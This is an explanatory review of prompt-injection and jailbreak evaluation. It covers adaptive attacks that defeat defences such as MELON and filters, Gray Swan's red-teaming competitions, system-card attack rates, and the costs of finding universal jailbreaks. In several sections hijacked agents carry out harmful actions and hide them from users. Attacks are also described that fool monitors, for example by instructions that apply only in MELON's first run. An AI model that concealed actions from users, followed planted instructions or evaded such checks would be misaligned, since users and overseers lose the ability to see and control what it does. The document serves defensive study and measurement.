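The contrast is clearest for MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate with AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting. Repeating the user's request cut the success rate of static attacks to as low as 1% in these tests, compared with about 30% in the tests by Shi and colleagues. It failed under adaptive attack because attackers could present their own task as a necessary step towards the user's, so a reminder of the user's task did not steer the agent away from the attacker's.

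Keeping MELON's design from the attacker protected the system a little, but not enough to rely on. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because the instruction must have come from the data rather than the user. An automated search that had no information about this design still succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacking model was given the published design, it learned to write instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

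Some of the rise from near zero to 90% comes from giving the attacker more attempts, not from adapting. The reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each goal, or 160 attempts, while AgentDojo's usual test allows one. Repeating a static attack 160 times would also raise its success rate, and the headline comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters to someone studying why defences fail, but the harm to a user whose files are stolen is the same either way.

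The human competitors beat all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on a subset of scenarios, and the search succeeded in 69% of them while the people succeeded in all. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of competitors beat it. However, the competitors had limited information about the systems they were attacking.

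### A standard for robustness, but no ranking

Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence robust if any one of these adaptive methods breaks it. Surviving all of them doesn't prove that a defence is robust. An evaluator can only try hard to break it, and a failed attempt is stronger evidence if it was thorough.

They also warn readers not to use their figures to rank the defences, though the figures are good evidence that each one can be beaten. They tested different defences on different benchmarks, with different attacks, to stay close to the original papers. The 100% for Circuit Breakers is a rate of jailbreaks on HarmBench, while the 71% for PIGuard is a rate of agent hijacking on AgentDojo. Even between two filters tested the same way, a gap of 20 points might close if the search ran for another day.

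PromptArmor, against which 0% of attacks succeeded in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, isn't among the 12. Its developers did try automated attacks on it, but Nasr and colleagues cite their work as an example of how researchers typically borrow a generic attack instead of designing one for the defence. The 0% may hold up against an attacker who targets PromptArmor directly, but this kind of test has misled people too often to assume it will.

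### Is the attacker too strong?

One objection is that few real attackers resemble the ones in the study. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power and, in some cases, the model's internal scores. A stranger who wants a contract from the email assistant is unlikely to train a model to get it. On this view, a defence that stops everyone except a well-funded laboratory is a success, and it is misleading to call it broken because it failed such a test.

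Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Computer security has long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't seem strong just because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computing needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has, whereas some of these defences might be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary AI chips.

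The reply is convincing about the use of the word "robust". It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to install a filter, since most attackers may be people who copy a message from the internet. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A separate measurement of the resources an attack requires would be useful to such a developer.

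Anthropic raises a more specific form of this objection about its own tests, in which automated attackers practise on the same scenarios the test uses and get many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and every attempt increases the chance that somebody notices them.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers need to know the exact set-up. CAISI's attacks worked on user tasks and in workplaces that the red team hadn't practised on, which suggests they may not need to, but the test covered only one model, from 2024. Whether anyone would notice the failed attempts depends on the product, since an attacker with a private copy can make them there unnoticed. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that outsiders can't buy or copy, such as an assistant that a bank has built for its own staff.

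### Current models under a stronger attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports both static and adaptive tests of prompt injection. For the static test, the security company Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from its red-teaming competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against the earlier Claude Opus 5. For most models from other developers, the figure was between 24% and 53%.

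Anthropic notes that models used as targets in a competition usually do worse on the attacks it produced, because competitors tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score then measures how well a model resists attacks written for other models. A static benchmark also changes as people add to it. In July The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%, less than half the September figure. The September report covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, but the new attacks may not explain the whole rise, because a safety classifier could by then pass some requests to an older model.

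For the adaptive test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger version of Shade, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran that on the same scenarios. Anthropic gives the results with and without its "probes", which inspect the material an agent receives from its tools and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. All these figures are for models that reason before answering:

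| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Replacing the older attacker with a stronger one raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 without probes from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker but less safe under the stronger one. Both are frontier models from 2026, so the pattern that CAISI found in a 2024 model persists.

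Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by 80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Which result matters more depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone stops them. On Sonnet 5, the probes removed only about a fifth of the successes, so a safeguard's benefit can depend heavily on the model it protects.

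Much of the row for Fable 5.1 describes another model, because a classifier hands any request it suspects concerns hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is evidence that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks well, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached it. Customers use the classifier and both models together, so the 56.87% is the relevant figure for them. The result also shows that a safeguard against one danger (help with hacking) can make a system more vulnerable to another.

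Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a useful stress test with a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't expect such rates in real use. It still plans to make this attacker its main benchmark for coding. The test could have been harder on the models in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained on Opus 5 might have scored well above 2.68% from the start, and one trained to evade the probes might succeed more often than the last column shows.

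Results were much better when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, or 0.07%, and the probes made no difference. This is a good result against an attacker that had practised on the test's 14 scenarios. But Opus 5's rate on coding also looked low until Gray Swan improved the attacker, so a low rate against one adaptive attacker may not hold against a stronger one.

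A third test covered agents that use a web browser. Professional red teamers' attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. With probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in any of the 110 environments. The red teamers had developed these attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the test of Fable 5.1 and its safeguards was closer to a static one. If each environment counts as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks with the safeguards on is about 2.7%.

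Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Matching Opus 5 could mean very different levels of robustness, because Opus 5's rate in coding was 2.68% with one attacker and 90.93% with another.

### Designing an adaptive test

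A team testing the invented assistant's filter must first decide what the attackers know. Nasr and colleagues recommend the strongest assumption, that human attackers know the details of every defence in the system. The team could give its red teamers the filter's code and settings, and a copy of the assistant to practise on. A second group could work without the code. If the first group succeeded 60% of the time and the second 20%, the developer would know that much of the protection depends on keeping the code secret, so a leak would be serious.

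The red team needs to state its budget in attempts, hours and money, because "we tried adaptive attacks" could mean an afternoon's work. It also helps to record the success rate throughout. If the team is still finding better attacks on the last day, the final rate is only a lower limit on what a more patient attacker could achieve. The team should put the same effort into attacking the assistant without the filter. Otherwise, it will be comparing new attacks tailored to the filtered version with old, untailored attacks on the unfiltered one.

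Evaluators should withhold some tasks from the red team until the final test. For the assistant, the team might develop attacks while a simulated user asks for summaries and meeting times, then test them while the user asks for translations and draft replies. The attacker's goal of stealing a file can stay the same in both phases, since a real attacker would know what they wanted to steal. CAISI's test used this design, but Anthropic's coding test didn't, so its rates apply to an attacker who has practised on the exact scenario.

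Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts, but a team that relied on them alone in 2025 would have missed attacks that people found. The relative strengths of human and automated attackers may have changed since then. Gray Swan combines the two by building human insights into Shade. Nasr and colleagues suggest that researchers with little money spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, since a defence's designer is often best placed to see its weaknesses. They also suggest releasing the code with an easy way to try it, so that others can attack the defence too.

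An adaptive attacker is more likely than a static one to exploit the judge's errors. The attacker keeps whatever scores well, so the search will tend to find text that the judge wrongly counts as a successful hijacking. Suppose the judge is a model that reads the assistant's outgoing mail and counts any message that claims to have a contract attached. Many of the results might soon be messages that make this claim but have no attachment. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. The rest of the set-up needs checking too. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier Anthropic system cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before answering.

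Finally, the team has to try new attacks after every fix, because replaying the old ones shows only whether the fix stops those. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained models on examples of attacks, and all three failed against new ones. The same applies when the developer adds another layer of defence. After Munirathinam found a way past the detector of changes in writing style, the project's full set of detectors caught all 20 messages that had evaded that detector. But the attacker had written those messages to beat one detector and hadn't yet tried to beat the full set.

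Suppose the red team spends a week attacking the invented assistant's filter and reaches a success rate of 60%. The developer retrains the filter on the successful messages and replays them, and none gets through. The red team then spends a second week attacking the retrained filter and reaches 55%. The replay is a useful check that the retraining worked as intended, but the figure to compare with the original 60% is the 55%, which suggests that the fix achieved very little.

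## Public competitions between human attackers and AI agents

A public competition lets anyone who registers attack the target and pays them for successful attacks. Hundreds of competitors may think of attacks that a red team of two or three people or an automated search would miss, as they did in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Gray Swan has run two large competitions against AI agents, with help from AI developers and the British and American government institutes.

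### How a competition works

Gray Swan recruits participants through its website. It excludes people under 18 and anyone taking part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba, and bans automated tools. Each scenario describes an agent with a job, simulated tools and rules it must follow, and gives the participant a goal. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant has to get it to reveal someone else's records.

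Participants choose which scenario and which model to attack, but they don't know which model is which. For the competition published in 2026, the organisers gave the models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by false name. The model at the top of the list, which was selected by default, was therefore effectively random.

In the 2025 competition, AI judges ruled on each submission at once, and participants could appeal to experts at AISI and CAISI. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided $171,800 as follows, with a "break" meaning a successful attack:

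| Prize | Total | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Break more combinations of model and scenario than other participants |
| Payment per break | $45,000 | Make any valid break, up to a limit on the total number |
| First breaks | $25,800 | Be first to break one model in all of a week's new scenarios |
| Excessive refusals | $10,000 | Find harmless requests that the agents refuse |
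| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 new users to succeed |

Participants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), AISI and CAISI received all the data from the later competition, while developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model but not against any closed model.

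### Thirteen models under attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of the later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

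All the attacks were attempts at agent hijacking. The participant controlled one piece of data that the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use its tools several times.

Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and see the agent's responses before submitting one for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. These successes made up 3.2% of all attempts, including those not submitted. The published rates are calculated from all attempts, so they count a working attack that nobody submitted as a failure.

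Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about their target. That is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but the rates average over beginners and experts, and over early experiments and finished attacks, so a skilled attacker with the same knowledge should do better. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and turned off reasoning for most of the models. The rates may therefore differ a good deal from those for the products people use.

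More capable models weren't clearly safer. The correlation between scores on a test of scientific knowledge and attack success rates was −0.31, which isn't statistically significant. But with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so a strong relationship is still possible.

### Attacks the user doesn't notice

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one example, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. A malicious message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. The user sees an ordinary list and misses the deadline. The user could find out what happened from the agent's log, but few users read these logs.

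A program checked whether the agent had performed the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, such as whether it gave a false explanation. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so concealment did not affect the score in those scenarios.

The two judges' results can be separated, at least roughly:

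| Model | Harmful action performed | Share of those that also passed the second judge | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 16% | About 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 2% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, but Gemini performed the harmful action only about eight times as often. The rest of the gap is because Opus 4.5's replies were less likely to pass the second judge.

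Whether concealment should count depends on the harm. If the invented email assistant marks a message as read and tells the user, the user can still open the message. If it sends a contract to a stranger and tells the user, the user knows about the theft but can't undo it. A developer worried about theft should therefore use the first column of figures, and reporting both rates would let readers choose.

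### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and ran these 2,679 attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but seldom in the other direction. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

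Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. Only strong attacks would then succeed against a resistant model, while both strong and weak attacks would succeed against a weak one. This would produce the same asymmetry even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, so some of the attacks on Opus 4.5 may already have worked elsewhere.

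Under either explanation, someone who finds a way past the most robust model can probably use it against many others. The exact percentages are less certain, because with 44 attacks a rate near 50% could be wrong by 15 points in either direction. Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, because each had needed to work only once to count.

Some attacks worked in new settings with hardly any changes. A single participant succeeded 63 times across 21 scenarios and nine models with one template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation.

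### The 2025 competition and the temptation to see a trend

Gray Swan's earlier competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants broke every one of the 22 models in every type of scenario. They could attack an agent by chatting with it directly as well as by planting text in its data. The two competitions compare as follows:

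| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Types of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Concealment | Not a general requirement | Required in most scenarios |
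| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The published success rates don't show whether agents improved between the competitions. The rates of 3.4% and 3.2% are almost the same, but the 2025 paper also reports a rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, which is more than eight times the 2026 rate. The 27.1% is an average based on user sessions instead of attempts, and it includes attacks that the user could have noticed. The models, scenarios, prizes and participants also changed between the competitions, and any of these changes could have raised or lowered the rate.

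Organisers could measure trends across competitions by including an old model and a few old scenarios in each new one. If participants did four times as well against the old model as their predecessors had, the organisers would know that the attackers had improved and could take this into account when judging the newer models.

### Being broken once

A model can have a low attack success rate and still fail in every scenario if people attack it enough times. The 2025 competition averaged about 1,860 attempts per combination of model and scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 84%. So the fact that attackers broke every model in every type of scenario is little help in comparing the models.

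In the later competition, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. The difference is real, but the number of scenarios in which a model is broken also depends on how many attacks it faces. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. With the same 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 324 attempts would produce at least one success only 28% of the time.

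Very different figures can therefore describe the same model. The last two rows here come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Selected competition attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
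| Success with one strong attack from the benchmark | 4.7% |
| Success within 100 such attacks | 63% |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that people broke every model, but that the number of successful attacks they found differed sharply between models. A company choosing a model for its agents needs the second finding, because the first doesn't help it choose between them.

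### Who attacks what

The 50 most active participants in the later competition accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. People reuse their own methods, so these attempts weren't independent. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of just 0.01, the top 50's 239,000 attempts would have an effective sample size of about 4,900. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate against tool-using agents, but their 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% is almost certainly too narrow.

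Participants also decide where to spend their effort, and this can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, model B is twice as robust as model A in both scenarios:

| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Model B | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

Model B looks worse overall only because most people attacked it in the easy scenario. Averaging the rates for the two scenarios would give 11% for model A and 5.5% for model B, which correctly ranks model B as better.

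Difficulty can vary even more between real scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test in which one attacking program made 50 attempts in each of 21 scenarios against the same defended model. Its success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three where it never succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their ranking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different participants, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. The ranking also largely held when the organisers ran the same set of attacks against every model, with Opus 4.5 still the most robust. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the competition, did slightly better than two other models in the rerun, where attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time. The competition is therefore better evidence of which models are broadly strong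 or weak than of the size of the gaps between them.

Competitors could instead submit programs. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a competition that received 21 attacking programs and 20 defending programs for one fixed model. Organisers can run every attacker against every defender equally often, which solves the problem of uneven effort. But programs may not make the sudden changes of approach that make human attackers useful.

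### What the prizes reward

The 2025 rules counted only one break per participant for each model and scenario, so participants had good reason to move on after succeeding. This prevents people from being paid repeatedly for the same attack, but it also distorts the overall success rate. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another. A participant who stops after each success will need about two attempts in the first and 100 in the second. That makes two successes in 102 attempts, or about 2%, although the average of the two true rates is 25.5%.

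The same rules settled ties by speed, which encouraged participants to reuse a method that already worked. The bonus for breaking one model in every new scenario countered this incentive, because participants had to solve the hard scenarios too to win it. None of the prizes depended on how much harm a break would do in real life. A participant looking for money would therefore choose ten easy breaks that would do little harm over one difficult theft.

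Other contests have different incentives. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered $10,000 to the top four teams and nothing to the rest, so a team with little chance of placing had no financial reason to continue. A $15,000 contest run by Huntr rewards, among other things, the shortest successful prompt. Competitors may spend days shortening an attack that already works, which does little to help a developer who wants to know how many different attacks exist.

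A competition's rules also affect which attacks it finds. Competitors who can't use automated tools may miss attacks that a criminal using them would find, and some of the most capable state-backed attackers come from countries that Gray Swan excludes.

The organisers also have an interest in the results. Gray Swan sells red-teaming and protection for agents, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the later competition and advised on its design. Hiding the models' names and using a program to check the agents' actions made favouritism harder, but a different choice of scenarios might still have suited another developer's models better.

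### From attacks to benchmarks

A competition also produces attacks that developers can replay against later models. The organisers of the 2025 competition filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept 4,700 as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. When they ran it on 19 models, a single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition.

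On 30 June 2026, less than 15 months after the competition ended, Anthropic announced that it would stop reporting ART results. Its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished one from the next. Stronger attacks could still hijack them. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and safeguards off, an automated attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 13 of them.

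The replacement is the static test that Anthropic also used for Fable 5.1. It began with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a later competition. Choosing attacks that worked on many models filters out flukes, but a model could still get an excellent score despite a flaw that only it has.

Sharing a competition's attacks with developers can make the resulting benchmark outdated sooner. For the competition published in March 2026, Anthropic was to receive the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, which make up 1,294 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks, or 48%. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to make a model safer, but a fair test afterwards would use only the remaining attacks. Some of those may still be close copies of the shared ones, since the organisers removed duplicates only when the text was identical.

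Gray Swan plans to refresh its benchmark every quarter with new competitions. A developer can also invite people to attack its newest model directly. Anthropic did this for the first time with a one-week prompt injection bounty, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when Anthropic released that model in July 2026, so customers got the model before the results of what would have been the most up-to-date test.

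## Measuring a defence by the attacker's time and money

Attackers have eventually beaten most of the defences described so far. If they can beat nearly every defence, one more break isn't very informative, and it is more useful to know how much work the break took.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. Conventional computer security measures this effort as the "work factor", the computing an adversary needs to break a system. By this standard, a defence works if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth to the attacker.

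OpenAI takes a similar view in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take a lot of time and effort. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for only a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak and one failure ended the attack, an attacker who succeeded 90% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 exchanges. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker doesn't need a new one for each exchange, so studies of effort usually measure what it takes to find a universal one.

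### Costly to break or impossible to break

Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard and don't count a defence as robust if an attacker can break it with an affordable amount of computing. Each standard suits different decisions. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs ten hours to write an email that gets past the invented assistant's filter. The email costs $1,000, so a thief who wants one contract worth $500 won't bother, but one who can send the same email to 1,000 users pays only $1 per user.

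Measuring the time and money an attack takes helps a developer choose between two filters, or decide whether one is worth installing. The stricter standard is better for deciding whether a filter can be the only protection. That matters most when attackers can share a working attack, or when a single success would do irreversible harm.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another reason to value defences that only slow attackers down. The cost of building a system with a given capability falls quickly, so dangerous capabilities will eventually be available in systems with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the leading systems can give governments and others more time to prepare before that happens, which the report calls an "adaptation buffer". But attackers can switch products, so the buffer lasts only as long as every system with the capability is hard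 to break.

### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, they tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

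The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards, and has seen little sign that more capable models are harder to break.

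In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those particular attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

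### What a stopwatch misses

The 40-fold increase rests on one published time for each system. Search times can vary widely even when the tester and the system stay the same. Suppose that each time comes from a single search, and that a tester is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the later one would take at least 42 times as long (seven hours against 10 minutes) would be:

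1 / (1 + 42) = 2.3%

The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but poor evidence of how much harder. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two average times runs from about 1 to 1,600. The way each system failed is also useful evidence, since the later one had no publicly known weakness that the tester could reuse.

The time taken to break a system also depends on the testers' skill, and a team of two or three people may not be typical of experts, let alone of attackers. If the same team tests two systems in turn, it learns from breaking the first, so its time on the second may understate how much the defence has improved.

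Better tools have a similar effect. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied. An expert can now make many more attempts in an hour than when people typed each one. The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't show that safeguards have got worse since the seven-hour result. The two tests also covered different fields, cyberattacks and biology.

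Searches that end without success are easy to mishandle. Suppose five testers each spend up to ten hours attacking the invented assistant. One succeeds after two hours, another after four, and the other three give up at ten. The average time of the successful testers is three hours, which ignores the 30 hours that produced nothing. If the chance of success per hour is constant and the same for everyone, a better estimate divides all the hours by the number of successes:

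(2 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 2 = 18 hours

If all five testers had failed, the reasoning behind the rule of three would give a 95% lower bound of about 17 hours on the average time (50 hours divided by three). The developer could avoid these assumptions by reporting only that two of the five testers succeeded within ten hours.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

An automated search lets researchers compare models without relying on a tester's skill or mood. Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran one on models from four companies and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, published their paper, *AI Security Leaderboard*, in July 2026.

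Their taxonomy contains 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to strengthen it, 17 change its form, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red teamer put together.

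The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal in a field if it succeeded on at least 75% of that field's requests. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three rounds in a field:

| Round | Requests in the field | Successes needed |
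|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first round is lenient enough that few good attacks fail it. A combination with a true success rate of 75% across requests passes 97% of the time, while one with a true success rate of 20% passes 6% of the time.

The results divided the current models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
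|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The average cost per jailbreak is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Allowing only for chance in the number found, the 95% range for the average is about $46 to $74 for Grok and $180 to $440 for Gemini. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking of the two models is fairly secure.

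The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones. Against Grok, 77% of them were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model, so a skilled attacker could probably find a jailbreak while spending much less on queries than the random search required.

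FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every field tested. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one field, and no combination was universal in biology against any of the four models in the table.

Even the biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because the automated judge often marked real successes as failures. Human reviewers checked 600 replies, mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, and found that the judge had missed 20 of the 60 real successes in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed. The judge may miss fewer successes when an attack is very strong, and the expert's combinations did include ten universal biology jailbreaks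 against Grok 4.3. Still, some biology attacks that fell short may have been good enough to count.

### The price of finding one jailbreak

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate. They imagined an attacker who tries the combinations in random order, each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker tests that combination on more requests, up to 103 in all, and stops at the first combination that proves universal. A standard calculation set the limit at 103, which gives the attacker an 80% chance of recognising an attack that works 85% of the time and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

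The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × correction for near-copies

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the eight-request screen, and 20 of 1,000 combinations are universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, and tries 1,000/20 = 50 combinations per success. If the correction for near-copies is 2, the cost is:

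$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

Without the screen, each combination would need all 103 attempts and the cost would be $515. The published estimates show savings of a similar size:

| Field | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
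| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

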